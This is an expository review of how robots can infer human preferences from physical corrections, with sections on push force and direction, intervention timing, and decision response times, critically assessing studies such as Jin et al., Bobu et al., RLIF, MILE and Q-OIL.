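Torque can be converted into force. For *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), researchers recorded an extra trial in each arm position with nobody touching the robot, and subtracted the torque due to gravity. They then used the arm's geometry to calculate the force at the point where contact was likely strongest. Pang and colleagues describe no such conversion for their comparison of error types, so some of the differences they found may come from the arm's position.

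### What an F value from eight people can show

An F value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. A value of 347.8 means the average torque differed between error types by much more than the unexplained variation from run to run. It doesn't show how large the differences were in units of torque, or that people used more force in response to worse errors.

Its p-value is extremely small, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶, but the two numbers are consistent only if the analysis had about 276 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence left for estimating the noise. Averaging each person's runs of each kind first would have given 28, because eight people each corrected five kinds of run. The analysis therefore seems to have treated individual runs almost as if each came from a different person. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how these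 eight people behave, but little information about how much other people might differ.

The large F value is a little suspicious. With 276 error degrees of freedom, it implies that error type accounted for about 83% of the variation left after allowing for differences between people. Human behaviour is rarely that regular, but a robot that follows the same programmed path every time is. This makes it more plausible that the path and the arm's position, rather than people's feelings, produced much of the effect.

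A simpler and more useful statistic here would be how many of the eight participants pushed harder on safety errors than on task failures. If force were unrelated to the class of error, all eight would do so by chance only once in 256 experiments. Even then, the experiment would need to include several examples of each class and hold the robot's resistance constant.

Pang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the force of people's corrections varies systematically with what the robot does, but weak evidence that this force measures disapproval.

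### How long people waited

Pang and colleagues also measured the delay between the start of an error and the first push. It was typically 2 to 4 seconds and tended to be shorter for safety errors than for task failures. On error-free runs, people first touched the robot about 3 seconds after it started moving. So someone who pushes at 3 seconds may be responding to an error or expecting one.

If people usually react late, the robot has already done something wrong by the time they touch it, so it can treat the motion just before the push as an example of what not to do. In a second experiment, the researchers had the robot learn to carry a cup upright from one full demonstration and four corrections. Learning only from the corrected paths reduced the error in the cup's angle by more than 30%, compared with learning from demonstrations alone. Also using the motion before the push as a bad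 example brought the reduction to nearly 50%.

The robot got this benefit without treating force as a measure of feeling. It counted any push above 4.5 newtons as a correction, and the force of the push determined how far the path bent. The extra improvement came from what the robot had been doing before the person stepped in.

### Learning from direction alone

With so many other influences on force, ignoring it is tempting. The most developed case for doing so is the method of Jin and colleagues, which assumes only that a correction points in a direction that improves the motion. They write this condition as:

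⟨−∇J, a⟩ > 0

In this condition, J scores the robot's motion by what the person really wants, with lower scores being better, and a is the correction. The vector −∇J is the direction in which a small change to the robot's commands would lower J fastest. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching components and adding the results. A positive total means the correction points less than 90 degrees away from −∇J.

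The robot knows its own planned motion, so it can turn the condition into a statement about the unknown weights θ*:

⟨h, θ*⟩ + b < 0

Both h and b are proportional to the correction, so pushing twice as hard doubles both and leaves the inequality unchanged. This is how the method removes the effect of the correction's magnitude.

The robot starts with a region containing every set of weights it considers possible. Each correction cuts the region in two with a flat boundary, and the robot discards the part that violates the inequality. Its next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside what remains. The next cut always passes through the current guess, so guessing near the middle ensures that, with four unknown weights, each correction removes at least a quarter of the region. After ten corrections, no more than 5.6% of it is left.

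When only one weight is unknown, the method repeatedly halves the range of possible values. If the weight lies between 0 and 10, the robot first tries 5. If a correction implies a higher weight, the robot rules out everything below 5 and tries 7.5 next.

Jin and colleagues simulated a swinging pendulum to show why relying on the magnitude of corrections causes trouble. They compared their method, which uses only a correction's direction, with the kind of magnitude-based update that Bajcsy and colleagues use, giving both methods corrections of three fixed sizes. With the largest (0.00125), the magnitude-based method learned quickly, but after about 30 corrections the pendulum's motion suddenly got much worse. This didn't happen with the middle size (0.001), and with the smallest (0.0008) learning was slow. The directional method found the right weights every time.

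That is a narrow margin between unstable and slow, but the simulated person never eased off as the pendulum approached the right motion. Ana, Ben and Cara would ease off, because in their model force is proportional to the remaining error and never pushes the mug past its target. Experiments would need to test whether real people adjust their corrections this well.

### Seventeen people and a keyboard

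Jin and colleagues tested both methods with 17 volunteers from Purdue University's College of Engineering. In one game, participants taught a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, they taught a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate and land. They played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method they were using.

| | Direction only | Direction and magnitude |
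|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. With the magnitude-based method, participants also wasted an average of 0.82 rounds of the arm game before they began to succeed consistently, compared with none for direction alone. Ten of the 17 said the robot learning from direction felt much "smarter".

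These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence about the force of a push. Participants corrected the robot with a keyboard, and "magnitude" meant how long they held down a key, up to a maximum reached after half a second. They felt no resistance from the robot, whereas someone holding a real robot arm can feel how far it has moved. The two methods also learn differently, since one discards parts of a region and the other takes small steps from its current estimate. Some of the reduction in corrections may therefore come from discarding parts of the region rather than from ignoring magnitude.

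A separate study, *PrioriTouch* (2025), suggests that people find magnitudes hard to set. Eleven people gave feedback about a robot arm resting against their own arm or abdomen, either with magnitude-based controls or through descriptions. Ten preferred descriptions, and the group rated them significantly less mentally demanding and less irritating. But setting a control is a deliberate task, while people may shove without thinking about how hard, so the force of a shove could still reveal something about their disapproval even if they are bad at choosing magnitudes.

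### What direction leaves out

If Ana, Ben and Cara press down on the same robot arm at the same point in its motion, Jin and colleagues' method makes the same update for all three. It learns that the mug should be lower, but not how much any of them minds.

Over many corrections, the method can recover some of this. It estimates a weight for every feature, and the weights may eventually show that someone cares more about the height of a mug than about its tilt. Corrections that improve one feature at the expense of another reveal the most, because their direction shows which one the person is willing to sacrifice. But the weights describe the person's general priorities, so they can't show whether the person objected more strongly to this morning's mistake than to yesterday's.

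A robot that uses only the direction of a push also gives an accidental nudge as much influence as a determined shove. Suppose the right weight is 6 and the robot's first guess is 5. Someone's sleeve catches the arm and moves it the wrong way, so the robot rules out every weight above 5. Later corrections can only narrow the remaining range, so the robot will never get closer than 5, even if the person keeps pushing in the right direction.

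Jin and colleagues allow for mistakes by having the robot average several corrections before each cut, which helps if most of them are right. Zhu, She and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Imitation Learning Algorithm with Error Recovery for Human Direction Correction*, also warn that mistaken directional corrections can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Later methods still use cuts. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses them to teach a controller about safety, and likewise removes any part of the region that a correction appears to rule out. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) bases its cuts on comparisons between two motions, and allows for some of them being false.

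Magnitude could help here, even if it is a poor measure of disapproval, because a very light touch is more likely to be an accident. A robot might reasonably wait for more evidence before making a permanent cut. Many systems already do this crudely. Pang and colleagues' robot ignores forces below 4.5 newtons, and *Toward Interaction Dynamics* counts a push only if the sensor reads at least 5.

### When a strong push should teach the robot less

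Even a strong, deliberate push can be a bad reason to change a robot's weights. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot that represented only a cup's distance from the table learned from pushes meant to keep the cup upright. Its weights ended up unrelated to what the person wanted, and its path began to oscillate.

Their remedy is to estimate β from the effort the person seems to have wasted, and to shrink the update when β is low. The robot converts β into a probability that the push was about a feature it knows, and then multiplies its usual update by a probability that also takes account of how the features changed:

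change in weights = usual change × probability that a known objective explains the push

Suppose a robot knows only about height, and someone pushes it down with 3 newtons and sideways with 4, for a total force of 5 newtons. A straight downward push of 3 newtons would have had the same effect on height. If the usual change in the weight on height is 0.15 and the robot puts the probability at 10%, it changes the weight by 0.015. For a straight 3-newton push with a probability of 90%, it would change the weight by 0.135, nine times as much, even though the person used less force.

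The robot is right to learn little about height from a sideways push if the person was trying to correct something else, such as the angle of the cup. The person may mind a great deal, but the robot has no good reason to think they mind about height. In Bobu and colleagues' user study, participants reported significantly less unintended learning when the robot estimated its confidence (p = 0.0046). They did not feel that the robot understood them significantly better, which makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

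The method can also penalise force that has nothing to do with a missing feature. If the same person pushes in the same direction but twice as hard, with 6 newtons down and 8 sideways, the wasted effort, measured in squared newtons, rises from 25 − 9 = 16 to 100 − 36 = 64. The estimate of β then falls to a quarter, even though the person's aim is no worse. An urgent push that is slightly off target could therefore lead the robot to infer wrongly that it is missing a feature.

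The estimate of β also does not depend on how much the person wanted the result. It compares only pushes with the same effect on the known features, so the value of that effect cancels out, and the estimate measures how efficiently the person pushed.

A robot can also be confident about the wrong objective. In a related test, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these paths, the robot became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as robots consider more possible objectives, because one of them will usually fit a single push by coincidence.

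A robot therefore needs to decide separately how much to change its weights and how seriously to take the objection. When it can't explain a hard push, it may do best to change its weights very little but take the objection very seriously. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask what they meant when its confidence is low, and that an assistive robot could dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. Carrying on might be acceptable after a light touch, but it would be a poor response to someone who has shoved the robot's arm away from their face.

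## What the moment of intervention shows

A system that can't measure force can still record when a person stepped in. Ghosal and colleagues' model of an emergency stop already treats the timing of the press as informative. The time before the press is also evidence, because someone who stops a robot after 50 seconds put up with the first 49.

### Behaviour that is good enough

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues built a learning method on this idea. They assume that an expert supervisor considers some of a robot's possible behaviour good enough. The expert leaves the robot alone while it stays within that region, even if the expert would have done some things differently. As soon as the robot strays outside, the expert takes over and steers it back.

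The robot learns a cost, Q, for each action in each situation, and a fixed number B serves as the intervention threshold. Training pushes the costs to satisfy three rules:

- Actions the expert let pass cost no more than B.
- The last few actions before a takeover cost more than B.
- During a takeover, the expert's own action costs less than any alternative.

The first two rules only sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, so they can't show how bad an unacceptable action is. Training penalises a cost on the wrong side of B, but on the right side its distance from B makes no difference. With B at 0, the robot could give a near miss a cost of 0.1 and a crash a cost of 10, or give both 0.1, and satisfy these rules equally well.

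If people followed this model exactly, they would always step in at the same level of disapproval, unless the robot's behaviour worsened so suddenly that their disapproval jumped past the threshold. The moment of intervention would then show which situations the person considers equally bad. Suppose someone stops a robot when a full mug comes within 30 centimetres of a laptop, but waits until it is within 5 centimetres of a tray. Those two distances are equally bad to them, so they must care more about the laptop. Like the direction of a push, a yes-or-no signal can therefore show someone's priorities but not how strongly they objected on a given occasion.

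The longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), describes tests on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to learn a sharp right turn. The car learned to avoid collisions after 1,120 steps of driving, 311 of them by the human expert. A method that learned only from the expert's driving needed 560 steps, 223 by the expert, but its final steering was about 60% jerkier. It had mostly copied emergency recoveries, whereas the first car had learned what acceptable driving looked like from the stretches in which the expert did nothing.

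This worked with a supervisor who had trained to step in at about the same level of danger each time. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used an artificial expert that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The robot learned quickly at first, then levelled off because it received contradictory labels. They suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect. In another simulation, they varied the level of danger at which the expert stepped in. An expert who stepped in too eagerly did a lot of work and kept the robot from making instructive mistakes, while one who was too passive gave it too little to learn from.

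Designers also have to decide how many actions before the takeover to blame. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres of driving, because the car planned that far ahead. They judged that the expert's reaction time mattered less, but it would matter more in a task like Pang and colleagues', where people took seconds to respond.

A lack of intervention is evidence of approval only if the person is watching. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a robot exploring an area while they also sorted objects into categories, and reported difficulty dividing their attention. A robot that assumed its behavior was good enough whenever nobody intervened would sometimes mistake distraction for approval.

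### A fixed penalty for every intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns interventions into a reward. The robot receives −1 for the step just before a person steps in and 0 for every other step, so it learns to act in ways that people interrupt less. This helps because people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake hard, but one trained to avoid the intervention could learn not to get into that situation.

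Data from *Q-OIL* support the premise. The researchers estimated that people's actions while intervening led to the goal in an average of 3.16 times as many steps as the best available action. People's timing could be informative even when their corrections were poor.

The penalty is the same for every intervention, as in Zhang and colleagues' system, but differences in disapproval could still show up over many runs. If people interrupt one behaviour in nine runs out of ten and another in two out of ten, the average penalties per run are 0.9 and 0.2. These averages reflect the strength of disapproval only if people become steadily more likely to intervene as the value gap grows.

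Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisors compare their own preferred action with the robot's and intervene with a high probability, such as 95%, if the gap exceeds a threshold δ. Otherwise they intervene with a probability of 5%. A gap just above δ and a gap a hundred times larger both produce interventions 95% of the time, so the robot could not tell the two apart however often the situation was repeated.

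Timing still mattered a lot for learning the task. When a simulated robot hand had to rotate a pen, robots trained by these supervisors scored 78 on average, where 100 is a reference expert's score. Robots whose supervisors intervened at random scored 35. In a test with a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in about 20 minutes.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated supervisors may not represent real people. In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the allowed steps.

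### How large a gap it takes

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(human action) − expected Q(robot action) − c)

Here a higher Q means a better action, unlike in Spencer and colleagues' method. The first two terms give the gap in value between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below the value in brackets. When the gap equals c, the person intervenes half the time.

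| Value gap | Chance of intervening when c = 1 | Chance of intervening when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |

As with the walk across the room to stop a robot, when intervening takes more effort, an intervention is stronger evidence of a large gap and inaction is weaker evidence of approval. Suppose a system initially considers the two gaps equally likely. If the person does nothing, the probability of the larger gap falls to 19% when c is 1, but only to 35% when c is 2.

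Repeating the decision turns this into a model of timing. Suppose the person decides every second whether to intervene, with c at 2. They will wait 2 seconds on average if the gap is 2, and 15 seconds if it is 0.5. The probability of ten seconds passing without an intervention is about 0.1% with the larger gap and 50% with the smaller one. So the delay can be far more informative than the fact that the person intervened.

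This calculation probably exaggerates how much a delay reveals. Someone who has just decided that a fault is tolerable will usually still think so a second later, so their decisions aren't independent. The result also depends on how often the model assumes people decide. With ten decisions a second and the same c, the average wait for the smaller gap would be only 1.5 seconds.

Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid learning Q separately by assuming the person is noisily rational with β set to 1. The difference in value between two actions is then the natural logarithm of how many times more often the person would choose one than the other. If the person would lower the mug 7.4 times as often as keep it level, the difference is ln 7.4, or about 2. Because β is fixed, the model can still treat consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling when the feeling is weak.

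The learned gaps can't be compared across tasks, because Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c and the noise separately for each one. They set c to 3 for a simulated lunar lander, 150 for a simulated arm pressing a button, and 70 for a real arm. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 1 for the lander to 200 for the button. They chose these values to make the simulated interventions reasonably smooth and infrequent, and did not measure how much effort intervening took.

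### What the person expects the robot to do

In MILE, the person decides whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action, so they have to predict it. Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate this with a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone who expects a collision is likely to step in. They are less likely to do so if the jar is plastic, because a collision would do less harm.

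Suppose breaking the glass jar scores −10, knocking over the plastic one scores −2, and stopping the robot in time scores 0. With c at 1, someone who sees a 30% chance of a collision has an expected gap of 3 for the glass jar and intervenes 98% of the time. For the plastic jar, the gap is 0.6 and they intervene 34% of the time. Someone who trusts the robot more and sees a 5% chance of a collision has a gap of 0.5 for the glass jar and intervenes 31% of the time. A robot that observed only how often people intervened could conclude that the second person minds breaking the glass jar about as little as the first minds knocking over the plastic one.

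The wary person would interrupt the robot 98% of the time even if it was doing nothing wrong and was about to stop. An intervention therefore reflects both what the person fears will happen and how much they would mind if it did.

MILE trains two neural networks to separate these influences, one for what the person would do and another for what the person thinks the robot will do. Ten participants tested it by supervising a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. They first watched three attempts, which gave them an idea of the robot's abilities. They intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when they would intervene than a network trained only to recognise interventions or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

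This supports the model as a description of when people step in, at least when they know what the robot can do. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that the model assumes people have an accurate understanding of the robot. It also accounts for only the current situation, whereas real supervisors may let a robot fail for a while if they know they can recover.

### People often wait until the robot gets stuck

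*Q-OIL* tested whether people react to bad individual actions. The eight participants all knew how to operate robots remotely, and they supervised 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate the value of every situation and action, and used it to compare the moments when people took control with those when they didn't.

The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same in both cases. The difference was in its recent progress:

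progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

V is the estimated value of a situation. Because the robot earned a reward only for finishing, V mainly reflects how soon it could finish. If V was 0.6 eight steps ago and is still 0.6, the robot has made no progress, even if none of its movements was especially bad. People tended to take over when V had levelled off or fallen.

The researchers then tested simple rules for predicting interventions on data they had set aside. A rule based on progress did better than one based on the quality of the current action, though most of its predictions were still wrong. The progress rule identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. The action-quality rule identified 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct. Random guesses made at the observed rate of intervention were correct 8% of the time.

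The study's protocol may also partly explain the finding. According to the paper's appendix, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, it is less surprising that stalled progress predicted their interventions.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) notes that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a part of the task that it must get through to continue, and to return control once it is through. The participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* watched for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored.

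An intervention threshold can account for this if people's expectations change as they watch. Suppose one robot has just arrived beside a hole with a peg, and another has been hovering there for ten seconds. Both are in the same position and about to make the same movement, so a model based only on the current situation predicts the same chance of intervention for each. But the person watching the second robot has begun to think failure is more likely, so they expect less value from leaving it alone, which widens the gap.

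People may help a stuck robot because they want to finish the task, even if they don't strongly object to anything it has done. A robot that treated their help as a rebuke might learn to avoid situations where help was useful.

### Timing as a clue to the goal

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined whether the timing of people's corrections could help a robot work out what they wanted. It used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shapes into coloured holes. Sometimes the arm headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes, but it followed predetermined paths and everyone received the full bonus.

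The researchers trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene if a given hole were the right one. It used features such as how directly the arm was heading for that hole and how efficient its path had been. They then reversed the prediction:

P(goal | timing) ∝ P(timing | goal)

Suppose the arm is heading for hole B when someone grabs it. The timing is three times as likely if the right hole is A, because the arm would have been heading the wrong way for a while. The place where the person grabs the arm and the direction of their first movement are 1.5 times as likely if the right hole is B. Giving both clues equal weight makes A twice as likely as B. The researchers gave timing more weight because that worked best in their preliminary tests.

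Combining timing with the start of the physical correction gave better estimates of the goal than either clue alone, as long as the researchers left out corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's motion. When they included these late corrections, estimates that used timing as well were worse than those based on position and direction alone. Timing also didn't improve estimates based on where people let go of the arm, because they usually released it very close to the right hole, which left little to infer.

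The study also tested which features of the robot's motion helped predict when people would step in. A network that used seven features did better than one that used only the efficiency of the path, which suggests that people don't respond to a single measure of quality. Leaving out the arm's distance from the goal improved some predictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Q-OIL*'s emphasis on progress, because distance at one moment doesn't show whether a robot is stuck. The robots also failed in different ways. The arm in Wang and colleagues' study followed smooth paths that sometimes led to the wrong place, while the one in *Q-OIL* was still learning and could stall.

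### A steady decline or a peak and a drop

A person's opinion of a robot might worsen gradually until they step in, or the robot might start well, raise their hopes and then disappoint them. Wang compared these possibilities in the later study of temporal preferences, using the 876 corrections that people made in the first 90% of the robot's motion.

Under the steady-decline hypothesis, each moment leading up to an intervention is worse than the last. Under the peak-and-drop hypothesis, each moment is better than the last until a peak, then worse than the last until the person intervenes. Nobody can observe the peak directly, so the model has to estimate when it occurred. Both versions of the method turn the moments before an intervention into comparisons and train a neural network to assign values that fit them.

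The values from the steady-decline version were more useful in two tests. One compared the model's estimate of the goal with the true goal using KL divergence, a measure of error that is 0 for a perfect match. The error was 0.159 for the steady decline and 0.239 for the peak and drop, although the margins of error overlapped slightly. The other test measured how accurately the values predicted the time until the person intervened. The difference was clearer here, with an average error of 0.94 seconds for the steady decline and 1.11 seconds for the peak and drop.

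Wang also made these predictions after shuffling the order of the values. Accuracy fell significantly for five of the six models tested, so the way the values changed over time carried information that their overall level did not.

These results don't show that people's opinions really decline steadily. The model was trained to make its value fall at every step until an intervention, rather like a countdown, so it isn't surprising that the value helps to predict when the intervention will come. All the motions in the data also ended in a correction, so the test doesn't show whether the model could recognise a robot that people would have left alone. Like Wang's comparisons between corrected and original motions, the comparisons between steps don't record the size of a difference, so a slight disappointment and a near disaster could both produce a steady decline.

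### What the experiments measured

None of these studies measured the strength of disapproval directly. Wang says explicitly that a person's true evaluation of the robot is unobservable, which is why the study used goals and forecasts as substitutes. The others also measured something else:

| Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | Quality of driving and the amount of expert help needed |
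| Luo and colleagues | Performance on the task |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Success on the task, predictions of interventions, and users' ratings of the robot |
| *Q-OIL* | Predictions of interventions, and how well different learning methods performed |
| Wang and colleagues | Predictions of intervention times and estimates of the goal |
| Wang | Estimates of the goal and of the time until a correction |

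The users' ratings in Korkmaz and Bıyık's study come closest, but they covered the robot's overall performance before and after training. They can't show whether someone who intervened after 2 seconds minded more than someone who intervened after 10.

Researchers could test this directly by pausing the robot whenever a person stepped in and asking how bad its behaviour was. Asking might change how people behaved afterwards, so researchers could also give errors a known cost. For example, participants might lose 10 cents when the robot dropped one object and 5 dollars when it dropped another. If they stepped in earlier for the expensive object while the robot moved exactly the same way, that would be good evidence that timing reflects how much is at stake.

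### Why people step in early

An early intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the stakes are high, even if higher stakes make people intervene earlier. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug towards the edge of a table, and the person steps in as soon as the expected loss is as great as the effort of intervening. The expected loss is the probability they give to a spill multiplied by how much they would mind it. The table shows four changes, each of which can make the person intervene at 2 seconds instead of 5.

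| | Loss from a spill | Probability the person gives to a spill | Effort cost | Steps in after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | Starts at 0%, rises 10 points a second | 1 | 5 s |
| More at stake | 5 | Starts at 0%, rises 10 points a second | 1 | 2 s |
| More foresight | 2 | Starts at 0%, rises 25 points a second | 1 | 2 s |
| Less trust | 2 | Starts at 30%, rises 10 points a second | 1 | 2 s |
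| Easier to intervene | 2 | Starts at 0%, rises 10 points a second | 0.4 | 2 s |

The second row is the only one in which the person minds a spill more than in the starting case. A robot that took every early intervention as a sign of strong disapproval would be wrong about the other three rows.

Real supervisors differ in similar ways. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or expert operators, measured against the point at which the researchers had decided the robot would fail. The researchers suggest that novices were more cautious and relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to an obstacle. The scenario affected timing more than the operator's expertise did. Unnecessary early interventions can have causes other than low trust. In the earlier competence experiment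 by Wang and colleagues, people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes did so needlessly.

A late intervention is just as ambiguous. The person may have a mild objection that took time to reach their threshold for intervening, or they may have been looking elsewhere. They may also have trusted the robot to recover until a serious accident was about to happen, like the driver who brakes just before a collision. In that case they object strongly despite intervening late.

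A robot could start to tell these explanations apart by comparing the same person's interventions in different situations. Someone who distrusts the robot should step in early whether the mug is passing a laptop or a metal tray, as long as they would mind a spill in both places. Someone who trusts it but cares about the laptop should step in much earlier near the laptop than near the tray. This comparison works only if the robot moves the same way each time and the person can see the danger equally well.

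## What the speed of a response or movement shows

The delay before someone grabs a robot's arm includes the time they take to decide and the time they take to reach it. A robot could time these separately if the person's hand started on a sensor, because lifting it would mark the end of the decision and the start of the movement. Psychologists and neuroscientists have found, mostly in experiments without robots, that people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference and move faster toward goals they value more.

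### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is the standard model of how long people take to choose between two options. It assumes that a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide. The total starts at 0 and changes at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise that adds 1 to its variance every second. The person chooses one option if the total reaches +a and the other if it reaches −a. The drift represents how much more they value one option than the other. The barrier a represents how much evidence they want before choosing, so it is higher for cautious people.

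If the preferred option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the averages are:

mean choice = tanh(av)

mean time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av)

mean choice ÷ mean time = v ÷ a

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens out, so once a preference is strong, choices reveal little more about how strong it is. The response time, however, keeps falling as v rises.

| Drift (v) | Barrier (a) | Chooses the preferred option | Mean time | v ÷ a |
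|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 s | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 s | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s | 1 |

With the barrier at 2, someone with a drift of 1 picks the option they like less about once in 50 choices, and someone with a drift of 2 does so about once in 3,000. An observer would need to see many choices to tell these people apart from their choices alone, but the person with a drift of 1 also takes almost twice as long to decide.

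The person in the bottom row has the weaker preference but answers fastest, because they settle for less evidence, so speed alone doesn't reliably show the strength of a preference. The ratio v ÷ a doesn't either, since it is the same for this person as for the cautious person with a drift of 2.

Choices and response times together can separate a from v. The chance of choosing the preferred option is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av)), which is the noisily rational model with β equal to 2a and a value gap of v. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product av. Times supply the ratio v/a, and multiplying the product by this ratio gives v². *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can also reveal which option people prefer, without any assumption about how the noise in their choices is distributed.

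Speed doesn't help spot slips, at least in this model. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that, for a given drift and barrier, the time a decision takes doesn't depend on which option the person chooses.

### Learning what people want from how fast they choose

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone reveal little about which products people dislike most, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

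Their method asks people to choose between pairs of options and divides the average choice for each pair by the average time. It then fits a weight for each feature of the options, so what it learns from one pair also applies to others. Using decision times should help most when preferences are strong. In their analysis, the information in a choice is proportional to its variance, which falls by a factor of 53 between the top two rows of the table. When the system also uses times, the corresponding quantity depends on the mean decision time, which only halves.

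Li and colleagues tested this on a task in which a system has a limited time to find a person's favourite option and drops the less promising ones along the way. They used three sets of real choices and response times, including 42 people choosing between food gambles and 31 people judging snacks. In all three, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices. But the researchers had fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's data and used it to simulate their answers, so the test shows how much response times help if that model is right, without checking the model itself.

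The fitted values also differ between people. Among the 42 people choosing between food gambles, the barrier ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. If the least and most cautious of them had the same strength of preference, with a drift of 1, they would take an average of 0.44 and 2.43 seconds to decide, respectively. The time people needed to take in the question and respond, which the model treats as a separate fixed delay, also varied, from about 0.2 to 1.9 seconds.

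Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural networks, whose training data may include each pair only once, leaving no repeated answers to average. If a network is trained to predict the average time and its predictions are used to estimate the reward, any error in the predicted time distorts the reward. They designed a training objective in which small errors of this kind nearly cancel out. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, they prove that their method's error grows polynomially with the size of the rewards, rather than exponentially as it does with choices alone. The method also learned more accurate rewards in a test with a collection of about 500,000 generated images. The choices and times were again simulated, using an existing scoring model to represent what people wanted.

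### When a few people care a lot

Response times can also matter when people disagree. Suppose six out of ten people slightly prefer option A, with a drift of 0.5, and the other four strongly prefer option B, with a drift of 2 in the opposite direction. With a barrier of 2, A gets about 53% of the choices, yet the average preference favours B, since 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5. Someone who only counted votes would miss that B's supporters have the stronger preference, but could infer it from response times, because A's supporters take about 3 seconds on average and B's take about 1.

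Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times are enough to recover the average preference of an anonymous group, even if each person answers only once. They estimate the barrier mainly from the quickest responses. They tested the method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a reward today and a larger one up to a year later, and compared the results with the average of the preferences estimated for each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate was about 4 degrees from that average, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for a method that used choices alone.

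The improvement is real but small. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which was clearly not true of the people choosing between food gambles. If B's supporters were just hasty, the method could overestimate how strongly they felt.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, provide better evidence that real response times help predict what people will choose. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to work out someone's preferences from a few examples without further training. They used the same food-gamble data as Li and colleagues, but with people's actual answers. Given 16 examples from people it had not seen in training, the model predicted 70.5% of further choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. In a simulation, response times raised GPT-2's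 accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on people similar to them.

### Response times outside the laboratory

People in these experiments answered short questions while paying attention. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) covers the messier case of paid workers comparing answers from language models. Its method makes weaker assumptions than the drift-diffusion model. It compares times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those by one person, and assumes that the quicker ones reflect stronger preferences. With simulated times, it matched a method that used choices alone while using 61% to 83% as much data.

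The method did not help when it used real response times from 227 workers. The cause was probably not the method itself, because it improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points when the researchers replaced response times with how much the workers agreed with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the forms the workers filled in, because the recorded time included rating how strong their preference was, judging several qualities and justifying their choice, as well as choosing an answer.

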